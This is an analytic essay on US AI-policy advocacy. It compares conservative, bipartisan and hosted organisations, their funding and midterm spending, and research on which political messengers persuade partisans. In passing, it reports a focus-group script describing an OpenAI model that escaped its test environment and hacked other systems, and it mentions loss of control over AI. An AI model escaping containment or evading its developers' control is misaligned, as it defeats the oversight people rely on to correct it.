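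Eight figures means at least $10 million, the amount the America First Policy Institute planned to spend on AI over three years. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported soon after the launch that the Alliance had already held 15 meetings on Capitol Hill. That is fast for a group that was unknown a month earlier, although a meeting is only a chance to persuade someone. The example is of limited use to a funder with $500,000, because a small new group could not have bought this much attention.

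The Alliance combines the two routes. It is an independent group with its own managers, but the members of its policy council represent other institutions. It also got one of the benefits of hosting, which is help reaching other states. Marc Levin had that help from the State Policy Network, and the Alliance got something similar by agreement. Four days after the launch, the Family Policy Alliance (2026) announced a partnership to supply its Family Policy Councils around the country with AI resources, policy frameworks and advocacy tools. A partner can end such an agreement more easily than a host can disown its own program, but the Alliance did not have to spend years finding allies state by state.

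### How much of the agenda is about severe risk

The Alliance has three policy pillars. The first, "Protecting the American Family", is about holding technology companies accountable for harm to families, giving parents control, and getting classroom software designed for learning instead of engagement. The second, "Workforce & Economic Impact", is about defending workers and creators who are training their own replacements, and communities that bear the costs of the industry's growth. The Alliance favors AI that adds to human labor.

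The third pillar, "American AI the American Way", is the only one that comes close to addressing severe risk. It calls for AI to stay under democratic control, for protection against foreign adversaries, and for an end to billionaires building AI that endangers national security. It also defends federalism and subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest capable level of government should decide. An analyst could fit a lot under national security, including the theft of a powerful model by a foreign government or the use of one to build a weapon. Loss of control is harder to fit in, because the pillar is about who controls AI, which presumes that somebody can.

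The launch video asked, "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" but then described grieving families, suicide notes and online predators. The polling that the Alliance commissioned for the launch had the same emphasis. It found that 83 percent of likely voters were concerned about AI development and that 88 percent wanted to ban chatbots from discussing ways to commit suicide. Other questions covered companies' legal liability and billionaires' influence over politicians, but none of the published results dealt with weapons or with AI that its developers cannot correct. The most quotable result, a 77 to 13 percent preference for a candidate who wants safeguards, came from a lopsided question in which the rival candidate believed that the United States cannot restrict AI at all because of China, which few politicians would say. In an op-ed, Kelly compared the task to the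 American space program and called for safe children, a secure nation and a sound economy.

On a rough count, severe risk could occupy about half of one pillar out of three. The Alliance works only on AI, so loss of control doesn't have to compete with tax cuts for attention, as it would inside a think tank. But it does have to compete with other AI issues, including the deaths of children, and any sensible advocate would lead with those deaths.

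One reason a funder might still want to support it is that the Alliance has made a conservative case for regulation, which Dagan and Teles expected to be difficult. Littlejohn compares markets to rivers. The Army Corps of Engineers can't stop a river, he argues, but it can channel one so that it doesn't flood nearby towns, and government should treat technology the same way. A Republican who accepts this about chatbots has accepted the principle that a law on dangerous models would need. So far there is little evidence about whether that Republican would apply it to dangerous models.

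The other reason is that defending states' power to regulate AI protects catastrophic risk laws as well as child safety laws. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and a broad federal preemption would probably override them. Conservatives who oppose preemption to protect children are therefore also helping to preserve those laws.

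But the slogan is conditional, and the protections it demands are for families, workers and communities. Congress could offer strong rules on chatbots and children in exchange for preempting everything else, including the California and New York laws. The Alliance could accept that deal and truthfully claim a victory. A group that cared mainly about severe risk would have to fight it, so the two would be allies until the final negotiation and only then find out that they wanted different things.

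Some conservatives have asked for more than the Alliance does. In May 2026, more than 60 people affiliated with President Trump, including Steve Bannon, sent a letter urging the White House to require a government review of the most powerful models before their release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). They too talked about power, warning of "unelected elites". The letter suggests that the Alliance's agenda reflects the institutions on its council more than any fixed limit on what the right will support, though about 60 signatures don't show what most Republicans think. A new group with different founders could use the letter as a starting point.

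### An older group with a liberal parent

Conservatives Concerned About the Death Penalty is an older test of whether a conservative group can earn trust without a conservative institution behind it. It began with conservatives in Montana and went national in 2013 with a launch at the Conservative Political Action Conference, the movement's largest annual gathering. Legally, it was a hosted project of Equal Justice USA, a criminal justice reform group that had campaigned against executions for years and that few conservatives would have considered part of their movement. A host normally lends a project its reputation, but Equal Justice USA had none on the right, so the project had to build its own, as a new one-sided organization would.

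It did so mainly through the people it chose. One of its national organizers, Marc Hyden, had been a field representative for the National Rifle Association. The group argued that capital punishment is an expensive government program that makes fatal mistakes, and that a pro-life movement should be uneasy about it. It did not rely on the usual liberal arguments about race and poverty.

The parent gave the project a payroll, tax-exempt status and people who knew how repeal campaigns worked. Without the parent, the project probably would not have existed. A large majority of Republicans supported the death penalty in 2013, and a conservative think tank that campaigned for repeal would have annoyed many of its own donors and allies. This may be the best argument for building outside ideological institutions. Some conservative positions have sincere supporters but no conservative institution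 willing to house them, and concern about losing control of AI may be one.

The parent was also a liability because it gave defenders of capital punishment an easy way to dismiss the project as a liberal campaign with conservative spokesmen. The group was open about the connection, which helped against a charge of deception but did not remove the problem. The connection could have put Republican politicians off, but by the group's own count, 40 Republican state legislators sponsored repeal bills in 2016, up from 4 in 2000. In 2015 Nebraska's majority-Republican legislature voted to repeal the death penalty and then overrode the Republican governor's veto.

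The group deserves only part of the credit for this. Ernie Chambers, an independent in the Nebraska legislature, had been proposing repeal for decades, and some of the increase in sponsors came before the group went national. Still, the group's origins don't seem to have put off many legislators, who could meet Hyden and judge for themselves whether he was a conservative. Voters had less chance to do that. In November 2016 about 61 percent of them voted to bring back the death penalty, though probably because they supported it and not because of the group's parent organization.

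### Looking manufactured

The main objection to new groups is that they have no record. A congressional aide can look up what Heritage thought about regulation in 1995, but a six-week-old group with $10 million has no past positions to check, and people naturally wonder who is funding it. On the right, the suspicion is usually that liberals or AI safety donors have hired conservatives to front their cause.

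This suspicion already extends to AI. Curtis (2026) made the accusation in July 2026 on Townhall, a conservative site, in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. The Washington Examiner ran a similar headline, *From effective altruists to MAGA*, about Humans First, which relaunched as a conservative group after a one-month experiment. Neither article is about the Alliance, but an aide who has read a story like these will be warier of the next unfamiliar group that describes itself as conservative.

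The founders reply, in effect, that the people behind the new organization have track records. Kelly worked for a Republican governor, and Estes has been campaigning on children's safety for some time. The council's member groups have their own histories, and *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) traces the Alliance to earlier fights over children online. This is a good answer to whether these are real conservatives, but the launch announcement named no donors, so the question about money remains open.

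Borrowing a reputation also requires the owner's permission. The announcement listed the Heritage Foundation among the nine organizations, Axios repeated this, and Macias still had Heritage on the list a week later. But The Daily Signal, which Heritage founded, had to correct Mitchell's story with an editor's note stating that Heritage was not part of the Alliance. The explanation may be innocent, since someone at Heritage might have joined the council in a personal capacity. Even so, the Alliance could not use the most famous name on its list, a problem that a project housed at Heritage would not have had.

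The midterm elections brought suspicion from the other direction. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports about $2 million in Alliance spending for three Republican Senate candidates: Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa. In Kansas, the Alliance bought an ad supporting Senator Roger Marshall that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". That message is strange from a group founded to demand regulation, and makes more sense as an attempt to look like a loyal Republican organization, which a group without a record may feel it has to do.

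*The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a progressive guide to AI politics, went further and classed the Alliance as an ally of Leading the Future, the super PAC that the Alliance had presented as an opponent at its own launch. The account of the Alliance's founding strongly suggests otherwise, and Gage took the spending figures from White and another news outlet. But the Kansas ad makes the mistake understandable, if it is one. All four candidates lost in a Democratic wave, so the Alliance gave up some of its credibility to support senators who will not be in office to vote on the next AI bill.

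## The case for explicitly bipartisan organizations

A group with friends in both parties would have had less to repair after the 2026 midterms. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so in January they will take over the committees that Senator Cruz and other Republicans have run. Until President Trump's term ends in January 2029, any federal AI law will need Democrats to bring it to a vote and either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so they will need Republican senators' votes before they reach Trump.

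A project at a conservative think tank can reach some of these people, and so can the Alliance for a Better Future. But somebody has to get both parties to agree on the same text, and groups that speak to only one party are badly placed to do it. Paul Ryan and Nancy Pelosi, who led opposing parties in the House, said in a joint interview that "most of what we actually pass is bipartisan". Current Affairs' *The Curse of Bipartisanship* (2018), a critique from the left, quotes them with some scorn. Many such laws are minor, but the remark still fairly describes how Congress works.

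Issues can also come to belong to one party. In 2008 both presidential candidates and President George W. Bush wanted to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay. By 2016 the question divided the parties completely, as Hurlburt and Polimedio (2016) point out in *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?*, a study for the think tank New America. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, many Republicans will oppose it for that reason alone, and a bipartisan organization is partly meant to prevent this. It may not succeed, since human rights groups had built a bipartisan coalition to close Guantánamo and still lost ground with Republicans.

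### One staff that speaks to everyone

The simplest design is one staff with one set of positions. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) on this model in late 2023. According to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, the group is a 501(c)(4) that works on current harms, national security and emerging risks, and it refuses money from for-profit corporations. Its donors include the Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy.

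ARI's analysts can take the same paper to a Republican office and a Democratic one, and aides who compare notes will find they heard the same thing. But the paper has to be acceptable to both offices. ARI's ten principles include "maintaining America's lead", which suits a China hawk, and "building regulatory muscle", which suits a progressive. An analyst who thinks these two aims conflict may find it hard to say so.

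The bipartisan design seems to work well for gathering signatures. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, ARI helped organize a letter against the federal ban on state AI laws that 130 Republican state legislators, 129 Democrats and one independent signed. If the count is right, few one-sided groups could have produced such an evenly split list. But the letter only asked Congress not to stop states from regulating AI, which is easier to agree on than a rule for AI developers.

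The Alliance for Secure AI, a separate group from the Alliance for a Better Future, also has a single staff but varies its message. It launched in June 2025 as a 501(c)(3), according to Wikipedia's *Alliance for Secure AI*. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, was an organizer in the Tea Party, the small-government movement that began in 2009, and has also run campaigns for criminal justice reform.

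On June 30, 2025, the day before the Senate struck down the ban on state AI laws, the group began a six-figure advertising campaign around Washington. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two ads. The one on Fox News and Newsmax used a clip from the podcast of Cruz, who had championed the ban. In the clip, Cruz asked Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk put them at about 20 percent. The ad then showed Steve Bannon warning about tech workers losing their jobs. The other ad, on MSNBC and CNN, showed the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders talking about jobs.

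The clips were real, but someone who saw both spots might wonder what the group itself was most worried about. The group may not have needed two messages. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to record their reactions to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one script worked with all of them. That script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only afterwards raised catastrophic risks and proposed specific rules.

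An earlier version used warnings from Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing but conservatives did not, which suggests the Musk clip on Fox News may not persuade conservatives either. Focus groups are small, and the researchers changed other lines between the two rounds, so the escape story may not fully explain the better response. Still, conservatives in both rounds accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, and a bipartisan group could use that finding without running two campaigns.

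### One parent with an arm for each party

Carson also co-founded Public First Action in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, as a counterweight to Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC network. They planned separate Republican and Democratic super PACs from the start and hoped to raise $50 million, according to a report in The Hill quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. Public First Action supports more transparency from leading AI companies and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes preemption of state AI laws.

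The parent organization is a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a tracker of technology money in politics, lists the super PACs' leaders. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports how much cash they have.

| Entity | Whom it backs | Cash at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, the parent | Both parties | Not public |
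| Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson | Democrats | About $1.3 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart | Republicans | Nearly $315,000 |
| Public First PAC | Both parties | About $494,000 |

The parent holds most of the money. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, which is an obvious capture risk. In April it had more than $50 million in hand, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By June 30 it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, and Anthropic had not given again, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. About $60 million therefore came from other sources, and the law does not require the parent to name its donors.

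Separate arms can each speak as partisans, without having to find words that suit both parties. Stewart's PAC can praise Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for keeping AI chips from foreign adversaries, while Carson's PAC helps a Democrat who wrote a state AI law. But the parent still bears the consequences of what its arms and allies say. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, Public First Action's first advertisement supported two of Senator Blackburn's bills. One of them would write into law Trump's call for a national AI framework, which came in an order aimed at the state AI laws the group says it wants to protect.

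The group spent more on Democrats than on Republicans only because of its support for one candidate, Alex Bores, who was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Through roughly June 2026, the tracker counted $15.6 million in support of Democrats and $6.5 million in support of Republicans. Bores accounted for $13.2 million of the Democratic total, leaving about $2.4 million for all other Democrats.

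Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and agreed with much of what the group wanted. The two AI camps had together spent $27 million on the race, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher, who owed the group nothing, told both camps in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans, including polling of conservatives. It began with more than $7 million in advertising that featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Hawley does not face voters again until 2030, so his ads were more a reward for his positions than help with a race. Donalds was a stranger choice because Leading the Future was already putting $5 million behind his campaign for governor of Florida,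 so both sides of the fight over AI rules advertised for him. A group that badly wants Republican allies may fund some who are also allied with its opponents.

Leading the Future also has an arm for each party, so a bipartisan structure is not evidence of good intentions. The structure did protect both networks in November, when most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First Action can still approach the new majority through Carson, while the Alliance for a Better Future has no equivalent route.

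### A bipartisan body in someone else's institution

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense is a panel of former senior officials that has received its money through other institutions. It started in 2014 to examine whether the United States could handle a pandemic or a biological attack. Its chairs were Joseph Lieberman, the Democratic vice-presidential nominee in 2000, and Tom Ridge, a Republican and the first secretary of homeland security. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was its fiscal sponsor.

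Hudson no longer houses the commission. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's undated *Support Us* page lists its fiscal sponsor as the New Venture Fund, a charity that conservatives often attack as a channel for liberal money. In September 2025 the commission moved again, becoming an initiative of the Atlantic Council, a centrist foreign policy think tank (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025). Ridge and the director, Asha George, stayed through the moves, and the commission kept its name. Ridge now chairs it with Donna Shalala, who was President Clinton's health secretary.

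So the host's politics seem to have mattered little to the commission. People listened to it because of who its members were, and they could have taken their reputations to another host. Right on Crime could not have moved so easily. The commission also had an easier subject, because both parties want to prevent pandemics. A bipartisan panel on AI at Hudson would probably have more trouble, since its members would disagree about regulating companies.

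The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has a mixed record. In 2015 it issued 33 recommendations with 87 specific actions, all of which it thought the government could carry out within five years. According to its report *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), the government had by then completed 3, partly addressed 56, ignored 22, and taken only emergency steps on the other 6, after COVID-19 arrived. The commission had asked for the vice president to take charge of biodefense, but neither the Obama nor the Trump administration agreed.

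But some of its ideas outlasted changes of government. The 2015 report called for a national biodefense strategy, and Congress required one in a defense authorization act. The Trump administration published it in 2018 and the Biden administration updated it in 2022, as George (2023) told a House committee. The commission also says that the White House used some of its recommendations in the 2025 AI Action Plan. In June 2026 the commission held a meeting on AI and biological threats, so it is already working on one part of AI risk policy.

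A funder should not expect it to employ many people, though. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $4.6 million for it over two years, and the 2021 report lists a staff of four. Most of its influence comes from former officials near the end of their careers, so it can give AI specialists a platform but few jobs.

### Older bipartisan organizations

Four former Senate majority leaders, two from each party, founded the Bipartisan Policy Center in 2007. It brings together former officials and experts on a difficult subject and publishes the terms they can all accept. Its best-known early product was a 2010 plan to reduce the national debt, led by Pete Domenici, a former Republican senator, and Alice Rivlin, who had been Clinton's budget director. Congress did not adopt the plan. The center can show that people from both parties will write a detailed compromise together, and it trains staff to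 do this work. John Soroushian, a senior policy director at ARI, used to work there.

Adam Gelb, who had run Pew's work with the states on prisons, founded the Council on Criminal Justice in 2019. The council calls itself nonpartisan but balances its panels by party. For example, Alberto Gonzales and Loretta Lynch, attorneys general under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, led its commission on COVID-19 and the justice system. Its most useful product is probably information, since journalists across the political spectrum cite its regular reports on crime trends.

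The Justice Action Network, which began in 2015, is closer to what most AI groups want to be, because it lobbies. Holly Harris, a Republican lawyer from Kentucky, leads it, and its partners have included both the progressive Center for American Progress and the Tea Party group FreedomWorks. It campaigned for the First Step Act, which passed the Senate 87 to 12 in 2018. That is the best legislative result of the three, but Right on Crime and many others worked for the same bill. The network also started a decade after Levin did, when conservatives had already made prison reform respectable. Its bipartisan approach may have worked well at that stage but been a poor way to start the reform effort.

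### Bipartisan compromise and transpartisan agreement

Hurlburt and Polimedio would have predicted something like this. In the traditional bipartisan method, they write, experts who claim no ideology take research to established leaders in both parties and present the policy as neutral or as a compromise. Support then spreads outward from the center. In the transpartisan method, the idea first gains support among committed people on the left, the right or both, and politicians in the center are often the last to support it.

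Suppose Congress is considering a rule that AI companies must report serious incidents. Under a bipartisan compromise, Republicans might accept the rule if Democrats dropped a proposal to make companies liable for damage. Each side gives something up, and its activists can accuse it of selling out. Under a transpartisan agreement, a conservative group might support reporting because it distrusts technology billionaires, and a union might support it because it expects workers to be hurt first. Neither gives anything up. Republican senators who vote for the rule can cite the conservative group's support, and Democrats can cite the union's.

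The study's example of what goes wrong without such endorsements is the Common Core, a set of standards for what schoolchildren should learn. Experts developed it with money from centrist funders and support from governors of both parties. Conservative media figures attacked it, and left-wing activists followed. Its supporters had given Republican politicians no conservative reason to defend it and had let it become closely associated with President Obama. Seven state legislatures overturned or suspended the standards. Although the project lost the public argument, 42 states still used the standards when the study came out in 2016, a better result than its reputation suggests.

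Transpartisan coalitions also have a weakness: the narrow agreement that holds one together can leave it little to fall back on when politics change. From 2011, progressives, libertarians and Tea Party activists campaigned together to cut the Pentagon's budget. At a private retreat, they agreed to work only on the total and not to argue over which programs to cut or how to spend the savings. Defense spending fell for four years, and members take credit for helping to hold it down. Then the rise of ISIS and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014 made security urgent again, and defense hawks in both parties restored much of the money.

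Hurlburt and Polimedio conclude that these coalitions are better at blocking policies than at building them, with criminal justice as the exception. The July 2025 vote on state AI laws fits this pattern, since the coalition only had to say no. The coalition has kept growing. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Bannon, Sanders, Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck had all endorsed a declaration on AI that called for "Keeping Humans In Charge". Unions and a conservative think tank signed too. But the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's worst fears, and none of them had to agree on who would test a model or what would happen if it failed.

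The best argument for bipartisan organizations may be that somebody eventually has to settle those questions. Their staff can draft a text, have lawyers from both sides read it, and keep working on it after the famous signers have moved on. A bipartisan text can still be too weak, as safety advocates said of Obernolte and Trahan's draft. The drafters also need one-sided groups to do some persuading first, because a careful compromise is of little use to a Republican who can't explain it to Republican voters.

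### The charge that the staff are for show

People often suspect that bipartisan groups decide what they want and then hire a few people from the other party to look balanced. Experienced organizers share this suspicion. Michael Ostrolenk, who worked with Grover Norquist on several left-right campaigns, told Hurlburt and Polimedio that a group that finishes its campaign and then goes looking for some conservatives "will fail and I will cringe". Lydia Bean, who studied the attempt to win evangelicals over to climate legislation, said evangelicals "weren't even at the kids' table" when the coalition made decisions. Jim Turner, who once worked for Nader, argued that the strongest partisans are the best at working across party lines.

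Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a fair test because it publishes its staff's previous jobs. Of the nearly 40 people on its *Team* page, at least five have clear Democratic backgrounds, and four of them hold senior posts: Carson, the head of government affairs, the head of communications and the chief of staff. The clearest Republican cases are a vice president who was counsel to Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming and a scheduler who came from the Heritage Foundation. Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation is on the advisory board, but ARI says its advisers have no official authority over its decisions. Past jobs are a rough guide to politics, and most of the staff come from the military, universities or agencies. Still, a skeptical Republican aide would find some support for the charge in this list.

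ARI could reply that it hires by party to gain access to both parties' offices. Members of Congress mostly hire staff from their own party, so an organization that wants Republican offices to return its calls needs people who have worked in them. Barrasso's former counsel is still useful even though ARI wanted a Republican for the job. This is a convincing argument about access, but it leaves open who makes the decisions at ARI.

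On that question, the other designs do somewhat better. Stewart runs his own PAC, though Carson's PAC had spent more than twice as much by the summer. A conservative runs the whole Alliance for Secure AI. On the Biodefense Commission, Ridge has signed every major report alongside a Democrat. A Republican considering joining one of these groups could ask when a Republican there last changed the group's position on a bill.

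## Whom partisans believe

A Republican with influence inside a bipartisan group may still persuade fewer Republicans than one who speaks only as a conservative. Founders of one-sided groups expect this because they think conservatives will take the risk of losing control of AI seriously once other conservatives do, much as Right on Crime's famous signatories made prison reform respectable. Founders of bipartisan groups expect the opposite, because listeners have less reason to suspect a partisan motive when people who disagree about nearly everything give the same warning.

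Researchers have run experiments that bear on both ideas, mostly about climate change and COVID-19. Most measured the beliefs of the general public. None of the experiments below included congressional staff, the people an AI group most needs to convince.

### Conservatives talking about climate change

In the summer of 2019, Matthew Goldberg of Yale and three colleagues tested conservative messengers by running short online video ads about climate change. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly assigned zip codes in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, to get the ads or not. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical professor, the Republican president of a centrist think tank and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina. The general, for example, talked about military bases affected by rising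 seas.

People in the chosen zip codes got about seven videos each over a month. The researchers then surveyed 800 people who had received the ads and 800 who had not. Among Republicans, 41 percent of those who had received the ads thought global warming would harm future generations, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. The ads also seem to have raised the share of Republicans who thought humans cause warming (29 percent against 19) and the share who thought it is real (40 against 33). The survey included only 540 Republicans, so on a rough calculation the last gap could be chance, but the 16-point gap on harm to future generations almost certainly isn't.

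These are large effects for advertising, but it's unclear whether the messenger or the message produced them, because nobody in either district saw the same script from a liberal, or from a Republican and a Democrat together. Democrats who got the ads were also 6 points more likely to accept that warming is real and 9 points more likely to accept that humans cause it, which suggests that some of the effect came from the content. At least the conservative speakers did not put Democrats off. The researchers did not measure how long the effects lasted. Goldberg thinks people in politically mixed places are easier to persuade.

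In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) had 1,341 participants read a statement denying climate change and then a correction describing the scientific consensus. They attributed the correction at random to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan climate scientists. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, corrections attributed to Republicans worked best, regardless of the participant's own party.

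Democrats did not find Democrats most convincing, so people don't simply believe their own side. Benegal and Scruggs think this is because a Republican who accepts climate science has something to lose, so listeners of any party can infer that the speaker means it. Their example in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* is Inglis, who lost his 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change.

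This is less encouraging for AI groups than it first looks. Republicans have had a recognizable position on climate change for years, so a dissenter stands out. They have no equally settled position on AI, and a Republican who criticizes AI companies may annoy the White House without upsetting many voters. A conservative employed by an AI safety group may not appear to be sacrificing anything. The effect may also be fragile, since *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) reported much less success with such endorsements.

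### Policies with both parties behind them

The best experimental evidence for bipartisan groups comes from the pandemic. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports an August 2020 survey of 12,955 people in seven countries, including 3,318 Americans. Each person read a plan for either an 18-month lockdown that put case numbers first or a 6-month lockdown that put the economy first. The researchers attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts.

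People in every country liked a plan more when their own side proposed it than when the other side did. Plans from experts and from coalitions won broader support than plans from either side alone. In the fall of 2020 the researchers resurveyed 2,463 of the Americans about two policies on sharing vaccines with other countries and found the same pattern. People also tended to support plans from groups they felt warmly toward, although these feelings accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in support that other factors did not explain. The researchers did not vary these feelings, so they can't show that warmth caused the support.

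The coalition seems to have helped mostly because its plans did not come only from people the reader disliked. The researchers had predicted that partisans would prefer a coalition's plan to one from the other side, not that they would prefer it to one from their own. That preference is enough for a campaign that wants broad public approval for an AI bill, but less obviously enough for one that needs a dozen Republican senators, who mostly have to worry about Republicans. The experiment also tested a label that people read once, so it can't show whether they would keep trusting a bipartisan organization after hearing it attacked for a year.

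### What officials do with the same research

Officials may react to labels differently from the public. Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, asked policy analysts in the provincial government to rate the credibility of research excerpts on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy. He secretly switched the authors' names for half of them.

Doberstein summarizes his research in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. When he credited a paper by the Fraser Institute, a prominent right-wing think tank, to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher credibility rating nearly quadrupled. When he credited a University of Toronto paper to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-wing think tank, the odds fell by 68 percent. Academic research was rated most credible overall, followed by think tanks and then advocacy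 groups. Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, reported the same pattern among 701 analysts in four provinces.

These were career officials in Canada, where the civil service is supposed to be neutral. The closest American equivalent is probably a technical agency, such as the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. An analyst from Heritage might have to work harder to be believed there than in a Republican Senate office, and a union analyst might have to work harder there than in a Democratic one. None of the four forms of organization automatically has a university's advantage, but any of them can publish with academics.

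A Spanish experiment is more relevant to a funder, because it used real think tanks and measured what elected officials did afterwards. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (2024), García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,678 towns to six groups. Five groups got the same advice, which was to add photographs and information on festivals and landmarks to the town's Wikipedia page. In an earlier trial, such edits had increased overnight stays by tourists by 9 percent. The advice took little effort to follow, and neither party had any reason to object.

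Right-wing and left-wing local governments received emails that differed only in the source of the advice. The source was a think tank or newspaper on their own side, one on the other side, or a professor at the London School of Economics, whom Spanish politicians would not connect with either party. A neutral tourism center sent the emails, so officials learned the source only after opening them. The share of towns that made a recommended edit over the next seven months or so was as follows.

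| Who gave the advice | Towns that made a recommended edit |
|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 2.6% |
| Think tank on the other side | 2.7% |
| Newspaper on the other side | 3.0% |
| Professor with no obvious politics | 3.5% |
| Think tank on the same side | 4.2% |
| Newspaper on the same side | 4.2% |

Advice from the same side raised the rate by about 65 percent, while advice from the other side had almost no effect. The gain was about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly 30 more towns among the 1,900 or so that heard from their own side. Before publishing, the researchers asked 84 academics to predict the results. The academics expected about 34 percent of towns to act on advice from their own side. People who work on policy advice probably overestimate how often people follow it.

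The professor's result is in the middle, and it is too imprecise to distinguish from either the control group or the friendly think tanks. If the estimates are right and the audience is half left and half right, a think tank that writes to everyone gains about 1.7 points with its own half and 0.2 with the other. That averages roughly 0.9, the same as the professor's gain. Two think tanks that each write to their own side gain 1.7 points with both halves. This evidence favors funding one trusted group on each side over one neutral group for both, but the margin doesn't justify much confidence.

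In a follow-up survey, the researchers told 1,600 local politicians in Spain that research had shown a promising policy to be harmful. The politicians believed a neutral institution as readily as a friendly one, and believed an institution on the other side much less. A friendly source may still have been better than a neutral one at getting people to act. The researchers suggest that something besides belief affects whether officials adopt a policy. Officials may find it easier to defend a decision to colleagues when it came from an ally. An aide in Washington could privately accept that an AI model might help someone make a pathogen and still need a reason that a Republican senator can give in public.

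Editing a town's Wikipedia page is very different from supporting a federal law on AI. Officials who needed an ally's name before they would add photographs might need it more for a controversial mandate, or they might ignore names and think harder because more is at stake.

### What there is on AI itself

The closest evidence on how legislators respond to AI bills comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff 2026), which surveyed 129 state legislators around the start of 2022 and traced how several AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that early bills often kept bipartisan support when their sponsors relied on experts both parties found credible, especially academics, and avoided tying AI to subjects the parties already fought over. Sponsors who relied on civil rights groups or technology executives risked provoking the other party.

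This supports visible neutrality, at least while an issue is new. But only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and the paper covers only laws that passed, so it can't show how often bills failed despite support from respected academics. The paper also suggests that the bipartisan period was already ending as lobbying became better organized and the proposals became stricter.

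The public has not divided much along party lines over AI risk so far. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), between 84 and 87 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents thought AI posed at least some risk to society. Partisan attitudes to the companies are changing faster. Axios (2026) reported that in its annual poll with Harris, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Conservative messengers may therefore find it easier to warn Republicans about AI than about OpenAI. This is awkward for safety groups because most of the rules they want would apply to companies.

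Opinion can also move without an organized messenger. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the share of Republican local officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 43 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023. Among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 percent. Nearly all of the conservative groups now working on AI risk came later. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems a likelier cause than any think tank.

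Nobody appears to have published a randomized test in which Republicans and Democrats hear the same warning about AI risk from different partisan messengers. Engagious's focus groups compared scripts rather than messengers. Most participants had never heard of the escaped OpenAI model, so those moved by the story were reacting to the event and not to anyone's reputation. Participants also supported specific rules, such as government testing and a way to switch off AI systems in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds outside a focus group, a conservative organization might not have to persuade Republicans about loss of control before asking for their votes.

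When pollsters ask people directly whom they trust, partisans don't rank highest. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that wants much stricter limits on AI, the trusted sources on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five adults trusted nobody. These results cover all adults, and Republicans would probably trust international bodies less. People may also misjudge what persuades them, and few would tell a pollster that they wait for their own party to decide.

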